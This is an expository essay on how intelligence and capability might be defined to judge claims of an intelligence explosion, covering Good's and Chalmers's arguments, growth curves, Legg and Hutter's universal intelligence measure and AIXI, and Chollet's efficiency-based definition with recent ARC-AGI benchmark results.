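# Defining intelligence and capability to assess claims of unbounded growth

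## What a claim of unbounded growth needs from a definition

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines become able to design better machines, which design better ones still, raising machine intelligence far above the human level. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have argued about it for decades. Its defenders differ widely on how far intelligence would rise. Some claim it would go well past any person's, others that it would reach the limits of physics, and others that it would become infinite by a particular date.

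These are all claims about a quantity. Anyone who calls the growth fast or endless needs a measure, meaning a rule that assigns each system a number for its intelligence or capability. Failing that, they need at least an ordering, which ranks systems from less to more capable. A score out of 100 cannot grow without limit, however capable the systems become, but a count of problems solved perhaps can. An ordering has no growth rate because it doesn't give the size of the gaps between systems.

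### Good's argument

The classic statement comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Let an ultraintelligent machine be one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
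4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow, and it would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step leaves a small gap before the fourth, because a machine that can out-design people may not be able to design a machine better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers closes this gap in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the first such machine, then anything better than the best human design is also better than that machine. The next machine can likewise out-design its own designer, so the same reasoning applies to it.

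Good thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human attainments could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. He also thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but none of the four steps depends on the date.

Good did not claim that intelligence would become infinite. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had predicted an "explosive" development in science, which an endnote defines as far faster than anything that had happened before in any science. In the same essay, Good considered whether there might be a level that machines cannot pass, and thought it "odds on" that there is not. He had in mind machines that translate and compose at great speed but whose work looks uninspired beside that of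 gifted people. He was betting that machines would not get stuck below human genius, which leaves open whether intelligence has a highest level somewhere far above that.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises and three defined levels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

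1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

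Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that engineers could eventually emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people with foresight should produce it faster. He supports the second by arguing that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend. Biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to make it produce greater intelligence, whereas programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm.

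In the third premise, Chalmers adds to Good's reasoning the requirement that each machine exceed its creator by at least a fixed amount, which he calls δ. The argument needs this minimum because a series in which every machine improves on the last can still produce little total growth. Suppose the first gain is 10 percent, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on, halving each time. The improvements never stop, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. To secure steps of at least δ, Chalmers relies on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

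Chalmers grants that his argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems; otherwise, the notions of AI+ and AI++ make no sense. He makes the "simplifying assumption" that some measure gives a value to any system, and later sketches a version of the argument built on narrower capacities such as programming. Several commentators thought the assumption needed more work. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue of replies to Chalmers, reports that the AI researcher Marcus Hutter thought a better definition of universal intelligence was needed before anyone could say what an intelligence explosion is. The psychiatrist Chris Nunn doubted that such a definition would come easily, because information depends so much on context.

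Some premises also depend on the assumption more than others. The second premise needs only an ordering, which is enough to say whether a machine ranks above the most intelligent human. The third premise puts AI++ as far above us as we are above mice. This compares the sizes of two gaps, which an ordering does not provide.

### Three senses of "unbounded"

People who call the growth of machine intelligence unbounded may mean that machines will become far more intelligent than humans, that there is no highest level of intelligence, or that some quantity will go to infinity within a finite time. The first can be true even if the other two are false.

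If an exam has 1,000 problems and the best person alive can solve 50, a machine that solves 990 is far beyond every human but has almost reached the highest possible score. That limit comes from the measure, but the systems themselves can also have limits. Chalmers thinks the laws of physics limit both speed and intelligence, but that machines could still end up far beyond human capacity because human brains are probably nowhere near those limits.

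If a measure has no upper limit and a machine's score on it doubles every two years forever, the score will eventually exceed the best human's by any given factor. But it will be finite on every date, so the claim that it reaches infinity is false. This is unbounded growth, which passes every finite level of a measure, however long that takes. Growth that passes every finite level before some fixed date is different and can be called "singular growth".

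The second sense, unlike the first and third, concerns which levels exist. It doesn't imply that anything will reach them. The series of shrinking gains above could be measured on a scale with no upper limit and still level off at 21 percent.

People have used the word "singularity" for all of this and more. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense (change so rapid that its consequences become unpredictable), a strict sense (speed and intelligence go to infinity) and a moderate sense, which he adopts (Good's recursive process, with or without infinity). AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, notes that different versions have stressed exponential, double-exponential or hyperbolic progress. Recent technical work tends to be stricter. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) reserves the term for a capability that becomes infinite in finite time, and distinguishes this from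 growth that outpaces any exponential but approaches infinity only as time does. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses "singularity" for an end state, "intelligence explosion" for the process leading there, and "recursive self-improvement" for the mechanism.

Chalmers gives an example of how something could reach infinity by a fixed date. Suppose a machine takes two years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. Each successor does the same, but in half the time because it is twice as fast. The generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on, which adds up to four years. Infinitely many generations fit within that time, and intelligence rises by 10 percent at each one.

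*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) states that a quantity growing in steps reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the durations of the steps add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. If the durations had no finite total, only finitely many steps would fit before any given date, so the quantity would always be finite. It would also stay finite if the gains had a finite total, even after infinitely many steps.

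The rule depends on how quickly the steps shorten. Suppose the steps take two years, then one year, then eight months, then six months, with the nth step taking two years divided by n. Each step is shorter than the last, but their total length grows without limit, so the process never reaches infinity in a finite time. An observer who had timed the first three steps of this series and of Chalmers's would find only one difference, which is that the third step takes eight months here and six months in his.

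Taken literally, Chalmers's example would also reach physical limits long before growth became infinite. At 10 percent a generation, a thousandfold gain takes 73 generations, the last of which lasts about a hundredth of a trillionth of a second. Light travels roughly four thousandths of a millimetre in that time. Singular growth is best understood as a property of a model, and a sign that the model will stop describing anything real before the predicted date.

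### Growth rates and growth curves

People mix up two measures of how fast a quantity grows. Absolute growth is the number of units added in a given time, so going from 1 to 2 is the same growth as going from 2 to 3. Relative growth is the percentage added in that time, so going from 1 to 2 is the same growth as going from 2 to 4. Economists normally mean relative growth. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the intelligence explosion, points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that exponential growth counts as accelerating only in absolute terms.

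Four curves cover most of what the literature discusses. In the table, x is the quantity, dx/dt is its rate of change over time, and c, k and M are fixed positive numbers.

| Curve | Rule | Absolute growth | Relative growth | Passes every finite level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | dx/dt = c | constant | falls | yes, given unlimited time |
| Exponential | dx/dt = kx | rises | constant | yes, given unlimited time |
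| Hyperbolic | dx/dt = kx² | rises | rises | yes, before a fixed date |
| S-shaped (logistic) | dx/dt = kx(1 − x/M) | rises, then falls | falls | no, the ceiling is M |

The linear row shows that growth can be unbounded and still be very slow, since even a quantity that gains one unit a century grows without bound.

Exponential growth can be slow. Advocates of the intelligence explosion mostly envision machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, so a thousandfold increase is a fair yardstick. Thorstad calculates that this would take almost 350 years at 2 percent growth a year. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years, and only this faster rate resembles an explosion. This is why most authors propose hyperbolic growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand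 times its starting level within 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months.

A small change can turn exponential growth into singular growth, which reaches infinity in finite time. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in the models he reviewed. In exponential growth, a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to x. If the rate is instead proportional to x^1.1, and growth starts at 2 percent a year, x becomes infinite after 500 years. But x takes about 250 years to grow a thousandfold, while a quantity that doubles every two years does so in 20. So growth that never reaches infinity may transform everything within a generation, even when singular growth would take centuries to do so.

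Not all definitions of an "explosion" mention infinity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines one as a sustained rise in the relative growth rate as the technology level rises, and gives reaching infinity in finite time as another reasonable definition. In its model, both occur when the returns to research are above a threshold. At the threshold, the growth rate settles at a constant and growth is exponential. Below it, growth is slower than exponential.

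### What a growth claim must supply

No one can check a claim that intelligence will grow without bound unless the person making it supplies a quantity, a ranking that extends above humans, a scale, and a reason why growth continues.

The quantity has to be definite enough to settle simple cases. If a machine runs twice as fast and changes in no other way, it solves twice as many problems a day but cannot solve any problem that it could not solve before. Chalmers stipulates that speed alone does not count as greater intelligence, but someone who measured intelligence by problems solved per day would have to say that it had doubled. The two would then disagree about whether the same machine was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

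A claim of unbounded growth needs a ranking of intelligence that extends beyond the best human. Under Good's definition, a machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, so it ranks above them however the activities are weighted. But the claim also requires comparing machines with each other, and Good's definition provides no way to do that. If one machine is better at proofs and its successor is better at experiments, someone has to decide how much each activity counts before ranking them.

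The scale assigns numbers to the ranking, and the choice of numbers determines whether differences and ratios mean anything. Claims such as "far above", "a thousandfold" and "2 percent a year" need a scale, while "above the best human" needs only the ranking. Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one, so he restricts it to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence.

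A claim of unbounded growth also needs a reason why the growth will continue, which neither a definition nor a record of past growth can supply. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. It has not, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. The forecast failed because that pattern of growth did not last, even though population is easy to define and is measured on an undisputed scale. For intelligence, Chalmers offers the proportionality thesis as the reason growth would continue, but Thorstad denies that the thesis holds through many rounds of self-improvement.

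## Intelligence as success across many environments

Good's definition leaves open how much each intellectual activity counts. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) proposed a measure that settles this. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this definition into a formula that assigns a number to any agent, whether a person, a dog or a program.

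### The formula

An agent chooses actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it, so the same set-up can describe a chess game, a puzzle or a day's work.

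The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
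- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

Kolmogorov complexity is low for anything with a simple pattern, such as a string of a trillion zeros, which a short program can print in a loop. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the full list would reproduce them. The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, so the definition has to specify a "reference machine", a general-purpose computer on which all the programs run.

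Simple environments get more weight for two reasons. The first is that there are infinitely many environments, so equal weights would add up to infinity. The second is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, followed by 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that likewise rewards agents, on average, for preferring simple explanations.

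Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. An environment with an enormously intricate structure would still be trivially easy if it gave the full reward whatever the agent did.

The weights favour agents that do well in many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because it can only play chess, which is a single environment with a small weight. It would rank below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

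An agent's score doesn't depend on how it works inside. Legg and Hutter accept that an absurdly large look-up table could score highly. Speed alone doesn't raise the score, in line with Chalmers's stipulation, and the amount of computation doesn't count either. Slow learners do lose points, because they miss early rewards. The AI researcher François Chollet later went further and made learning efficiency central to a rival definition.

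### The agent with the highest score

Hutter had already defined the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It works as follows:

1. Give every computable environment a starting probability of 2^(−K), so that simpler ones begin as more likely.
2. After each observation, raise the probability of environments that predicted it well and lower the rest.
3. For each available action, work through every possible future and calculate the expected total reward, averaged over all the environments by their current probability.
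4. Take the action with the highest expected reward.

No computer can run this procedure. The first step requires the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, and finding it means checking whether any shorter program simulates the same environment. Some of those programs never finish, and no general method can identify all of them. Even if all the complexities were known, the third step would involve far too many futures to calculate.

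*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves the stronger result that no algorithm can converge on AIXI's choices, even by revising its answer forever. An algorithm can converge on the choices of a slightly worse agent, whose expected reward falls short of the best by an arbitrarily small margin.

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score either, since the weights also depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter therefore offer a definition of intelligence, not a test. They suggest estimating the score by trying an agent on a large random sample of environments, using a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity that also accounts for running time. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on building a practical test and found that it was not straightforward.

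### A toy case

Suppose there were only three environments and two agents, A and B.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Third | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A's score is 0.45 + 0.125 + 0.0125 = 0.5875, and B's is 0.25 + 0.175 + 0.1125 = 0.5375. A scores higher because it does well in the simplest environment, which has more weight than the other two together. B does better in the other two and has the higher average reward (0.7 against 0.5).

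A different reference machine could have a language that makes the third environment the simplest, at 1 bit, and the first the most complex, at 3 bits. The agents would behave as before and collect the same rewards, but A's score would fall to 0.1125 + 0.125 + 0.05 = 0.2875 and B's would rise to 0.0625 + 0.175 + 0.45 = 0.6875, putting B ahead.

The change matters for claims about growth because, if A had designed B as its successor, intelligence would have fallen by about 9 percent on the first machine and more than doubled on the second.

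### Does the ranking depend on the reference machine?

This problem is limited for Kolmogorov complexity itself, because any general-purpose computer can run another's programs through a translator. Switching machines therefore changes the complexity of anything by no more than the length of a translator. A few extra bits hardly matter when compressing a long file, but Legg and Hutter's formula puts complexity in the exponent. A difference of 2 bits can change an environment's weight fourfold, and a difference of 20 bits can change it by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can alter the ranking of agents.

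Changing the reference machine can do more than reorder agents with similar scores. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI itself can get close to the lowest possible score. The version of AIXI built for some ordinary reference machine takes a particular first action, and one can define an environment in which that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. One can then choose a new reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight. Under the new machine, the same AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

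The same trick can give a bad agent a high score. Leike and Hutter show that for any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives that policy a score very close to the maximum. They use an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no more reward once the agent deviates. If AIXI starts out believing that it is probably in such an environment, it will follow the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so. It never learns whether deviating would really end its rewards, because it would have to deviate to find out.

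The choice of reference machine affects actions more than predictions. A program that only predicts the next item in a sequence receives the correct answer after each prediction, so a bad starting assumption causes only a limited number of errors. An agent observes only the results of the actions it takes, so it can keep a false belief forever.

One reply is that these reference machines are contrived and sensible ones would mostly give similar scores. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that their own examples are unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". They considered requiring that the machine and some standard machine be able to run each other's programs with short translators, but this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard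 machine. The requirement may also exclude few contrived machines, since a machine that makes AIXI follow a given policy until that policy's expected future reward falls below a thousandth of the maximum needs at most 10 extra bits to run ordinary programs.

Leike and Hutter also describe an attempt by the physicist Markus Müller to identify natural machines by how easily other machines can simulate them. He gave each machine a probability on this basis and looked for a stable set of probabilities, but none exists. The problem is still open, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) claims only a partial answer.

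Another approach is to require the reference machine to have particular properties. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, allow negative rewards and require every environment to be as complex as its mirror image, in which rewards and punishments are swapped. An agent that ignores rewards then scores zero, which seems right. But they also show that, given a suitable way of encoding environments, any reference machine can be converted into one that meets this condition, so there are still a great many machines to choose from.

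Alexander and Hutter also suggest that the dependence on a reference machine could be useful, because there are many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wants to measure chess intelligence could choose a machine on which chess-related environments are the easiest to program. The formula then provides a family of measures, but no single ranking that holds for everyone. A claim that machine intelligence will grow on Legg and Hutter's measure is therefore incomplete without either a specified reference machine or a demonstration that the growth would occur on every reasonable one.

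### The no-free-lunch theorems

Some critics think a general measure of intelligence is impossible for a different reason. They cite the "no-free-lunch" theorems, a family of results about the limits of learning that people often summarise as proof that no learning method is better than any other. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a version that needs only counting. If there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and a learner has seen the right output for m of the inputs, then k^(n−m) rules still fit what it has seen.

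Suppose a panel has ten switches, and each one either turns on a lamp or does nothing. A learner has tried eight of them, and all eight turned on the lamp. Four possible rules fit these results, one for each combination of the last two switches, and the ninth switch turns on the lamp under two of them. If all the rules are equally likely, the eight successes are no evidence about the ninth switch, and no learner can predict it better than chance.

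Legg and Hutter report that Bruce Edmonds used such a theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. They reply that the theorem doesn't apply because it weights all problems equally, unlike their measure.

In the toy case, B beats A by 0.7 to 0.5 when the three environments have equal weights, so equal weighting alone does not produce a tie. A tie also requires a complete set of problems, in which every environment that favours B has a counterpart that favours A just as much. If we add a reversed version of each environment, where an agent that got 0.9 in the original gets 0.1, both agents average exactly 0.5. This tie still depends on equal weights, because B is ahead again if the original environments have even slightly more weight than their reversals.

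Equal weighting is also a strong assumption about the world. Almost all possible strings of data have no pattern, and at most one in 512 can be compressed by ten bits or more. So anyone who treats all strings as equally likely assumes that the world is almost certainly noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes this point and argues that a preference for simple explanations is enough for learning whenever the data are simple.

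*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a more careful argument, which doesn't claim that the world is noise. It infers from the theorems that there is no "distribution-independent" notion of general learning, meaning that any claim of generality presupposes some view about which tasks are likely. This is correct, and Legg and Hutter's formula meets the requirement by stating its weights. An agent can still be generally intelligent, but only relative to a weighting. The choice of weights remains open to challenge. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for choosing these weights.

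Some no-free-lunch results hold even when tasks are not weighted equally. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) discusses theorems showing that every learner fails at some tasks where another learner succeeds. These theorems rule out a learner that is best at everything, but a measure of general intelligence doesn't require one. In the toy case, A and B each beat the other on some tasks, and one of them still gets the higher score.

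*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry will probably not match a specialist at folding proteins, unless it contains specialised parts. This may well be true because resources are limited. But the theorem with equal weights gives the claim little support, because folding proteins and folding laundry are both highly structured tasks, far from an even mixture of all possible ones. A specialist that wins at one task can still have very low universal intelligence, as Deep Blue does.

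### The cap and the human position

No agent can score more than 1 on Legg and Hutter's measure, because no environment gives a total reward of more than 1 and the weights of all the environments add up to no more than 1. In the toy case, a perfect agent would score 0.875. Leike and Hutter add that every score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because some environments give no reward and others give the full reward whatever the agent does.

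Unbounded and singular growth are therefore both impossible on this measure. Legg and Hutter capped the rewards because an endless stream of them could otherwise add up to infinity, and because the cap meant they did not have to choose how much to discount later rewards.

A computable agent can never equal AIXI, but it can come arbitrarily close. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could store a table of AIXI's responses for a long enough initial period and do anything afterwards, since later rewards contribute very little. Such a table exists for a period of any length, although no general procedure can fill it in.

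Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, writes that the ceiling would, at face value, make an intelligence explosion impossible. One reason to doubt this, he suggests, is that in a society of agents all close to AIXI, a tiny advantage on the measure might decide which of them survives or gains power, much as a split second decides a race. He also notes that rescaling a capped score can make it go to infinity, though he doubts that this would be a real explosion.

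Hutter then asks how close humans are to the upper limit of intelligence. If they are far below it, there could be enough room above them for progress to look like an explosion to ordinary people, despite the limit. If they are already close to it, machines with enormous computing power but access to information comparable to ours would be more intelligent than people, though not incomprehensibly so.

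Hutter observes, in favour of the second possibility, that seemingly irrational behaviour often turns out to be rational once someone identifies the right goal. People may therefore already be nearly optimal at achieving their goals. Hutter writes, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either." His doubt rests mostly on extrapolation. Dogs are more intelligent than worms, humans are more intelligent than dogs, and he knows of no good argument that this progression should stop near humans.

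Five years earlier, Legg and Hutter had raised the opposite possibility, that humans might not score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms. Much of the human brain handles information from the human senses, but the formula covers every computable environment, and most of these are unlike the world people live in. They thought it would be hard to know without experiments.

Machines could still have much room to improve even if humans scored close to the maximum. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's performance in those of 100 bits or less almost completely determines its score. In the toy case, an agent that is perfect in the first two environments and gets nothing in the third scores 0.75, which is 86 percent of the maximum. Even if the third environment contained all of science,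 a successor that mastered it could add only 0.125 to the score.

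## Intelligence as efficiency in learning

An agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure depends on how well it performs, regardless of what it needed to reach that performance. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that this is the wrong thing to measure. He separates skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills.

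A developer can make a system skilled at a task by building in knowledge of the task or by training it on unlimited data. A chess program might beat a strong player after practising on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime, but it may have learned much less from each game than the player did. Under Chollet's definition, Legg and Hutter's enormous look-up table has almost no intelligence, because it contained its answers from the start.

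### The formula

In simplified form, Chollet's formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

- Value is how much the person doing the measuring cares about the task. It is zero for tasks that don't matter to them.
- Skill is the level of performance that the system has to reach.
- Generalisation difficulty, between 0 and 1, is the share of the solution that is missing from both the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.
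- Priors, also between 0 and 1, are the share of the solution that the system already has at the start.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the training offers, as a multiple of the information in the solution.

The full version also averages over a system's possible courses of training, so it gives a lower score to a system that reaches the required skill only some of the time.

Chollet counts experience by what a perfect learner could have taken from each example. A slow learner that needs the same lesson twice is therefore charged for it twice. Suppose three systems reach the same skill on a task, and that value and skill are both set to 1:

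| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Mostly pre-programmed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, because the "solution" is the shortest program that reaches the required skill, and, as with Kolmogorov complexity, no algorithm can find it in general. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for designing tests and doesn't claim it is the only correct definition.

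*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of it. Good's argument gives this doubt some support. A machine that already knew how to design better machines could start an intelligence explosion even if it never learned anything again. Under Chollet's definition, such a machine would be highly skilled but have very little intelligence.

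### The ARC tests

Chollet published the definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on knowledge people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist, and on small numbers and simple geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers should be useless. The aim is to hold priors and experience roughly equal, so that differences in score reflect differences in efficiency.

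This worked for several years. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition used brute-force search to solve about 20 percent of the puzzles. But by July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 percent on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

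The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes that these gains came partly from training on similar puzzles. A model can generate puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. As evidence, the foundation points out that Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' code for colours in its reasoning, although the code was not in the prompt. This shows that the model's training had included the format, but not how much this raised its score.

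ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small turn-based games instead of static puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and receives no instructions, so it has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. The foundation scores players as follows:

1. For each level that the AI finishes, divide the human baseline number of actions by the AI's number, and square the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent.
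2. Reduce any level score above 115 percent to 115 percent.
3. Average the levels of each game, with level 2 counting twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Unfinished levels score zero.
4. Limit the game's score to the weighted share of levels finished, which is 100 percent if the AI finishes them all.
5. Average over all the games.

*VISTA* (2026), which uses the official scorer, confirms that the 115 percent limit applies after squaring, so a level earns no more credit once the AI uses about 7 percent fewer actions than the baseline. The limit was lower at launch, when The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that no level could score above 100 percent.

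Under the revised rule, an AI can beat the baseline on individual levels, but its total can't exceed 100 percent. It can also reach 100 percent without matching the baseline on every level. In a five-level game, an AI that scores 115 percent on each of the first four levels can take almost 20 percent more actions than the baseline on the last one and still score 100 percent in total.

The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the testers who finished it, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number finished. Testers who never finished the level are excluded, so the baseline is still a higher standard than the average tester's performance. The foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two of ten testers finished each one. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48 percent. ARC-AGI-2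 had a similar gap. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that panels of people solved every puzzle, while the average individual scored 60 percent.

### One model with two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best score was 0.50 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation stops an AI after five times the baseline number of actions, so any level it finishes earns at least 4 percent. A total below 1 percent means the model finished hardly any levels. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 30.2 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

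Astra got that score with the foundation's standard harness, the software that controls the model's input and memory. This harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9 percent with another harness, the Provider Adapter, which also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The official harness had been discarding the model's reasoning after every action and dropping the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the same game repeatedly.

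TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points to another ARC Prize result, in which better memory helped Astra more than extra reasoning did. With its reasoning setting turned off, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

In Chollet's formula, intelligence is a property of a whole system, including what it stores and how it updates that information. Changing the harness changes the system, so 62.7 and 99.9 percent are the scores of two systems that share a model. Measuring growth therefore requires keeping the harness fixed. The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 percent is a fair comparison because the harness stayed the same, while a rise from 0.50 to 99.9 percent would include the effect of changing it.

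Some harnesses also contain human knowledge about the games. The foundation tested one built at Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game but left it at 0 on another. Chollet therefore rejects harnesses made for the benchmark and accepts general settings available to every customer, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. Astra scored 99.9 percent with general settings, so its result is hard to attribute to a harness made for the benchmark.

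A more serious problem is that both scores leave out most of the denominator in Chollet's formula, because they count actions inside the game and ignore everything the model learned beforehand. Chollet wrote in his 2019 paper that such a test should assume a fixed set of priors and that nobody should use it on systems with more, but language models start with vastly more.

Developers can also train models on similar games. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This is consistent with the idea that training on similar games produced part of the ARC-AGI-3 gain, but doesn't prove it.

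The score also no longer reflects improvement. In the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. Without the caps, a system that used half as many actions as the baseline would score 400 percent. ARC Prize says Astra has passed human parity on this measure, but doesn't claim it has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals.

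### Are humans general?

Chollet thinks human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, and compares it to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but cannot walk around on Venus. Likewise, people navigate well in two dimensions, less well in three and barely at all in four. They easily find short routes through a set of points, but do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. Chollet concludes that any measure of intelligence must specify a range of tasks, and he chooses human tasks. He sees no prior reason to think human efficiency is an upper bound.

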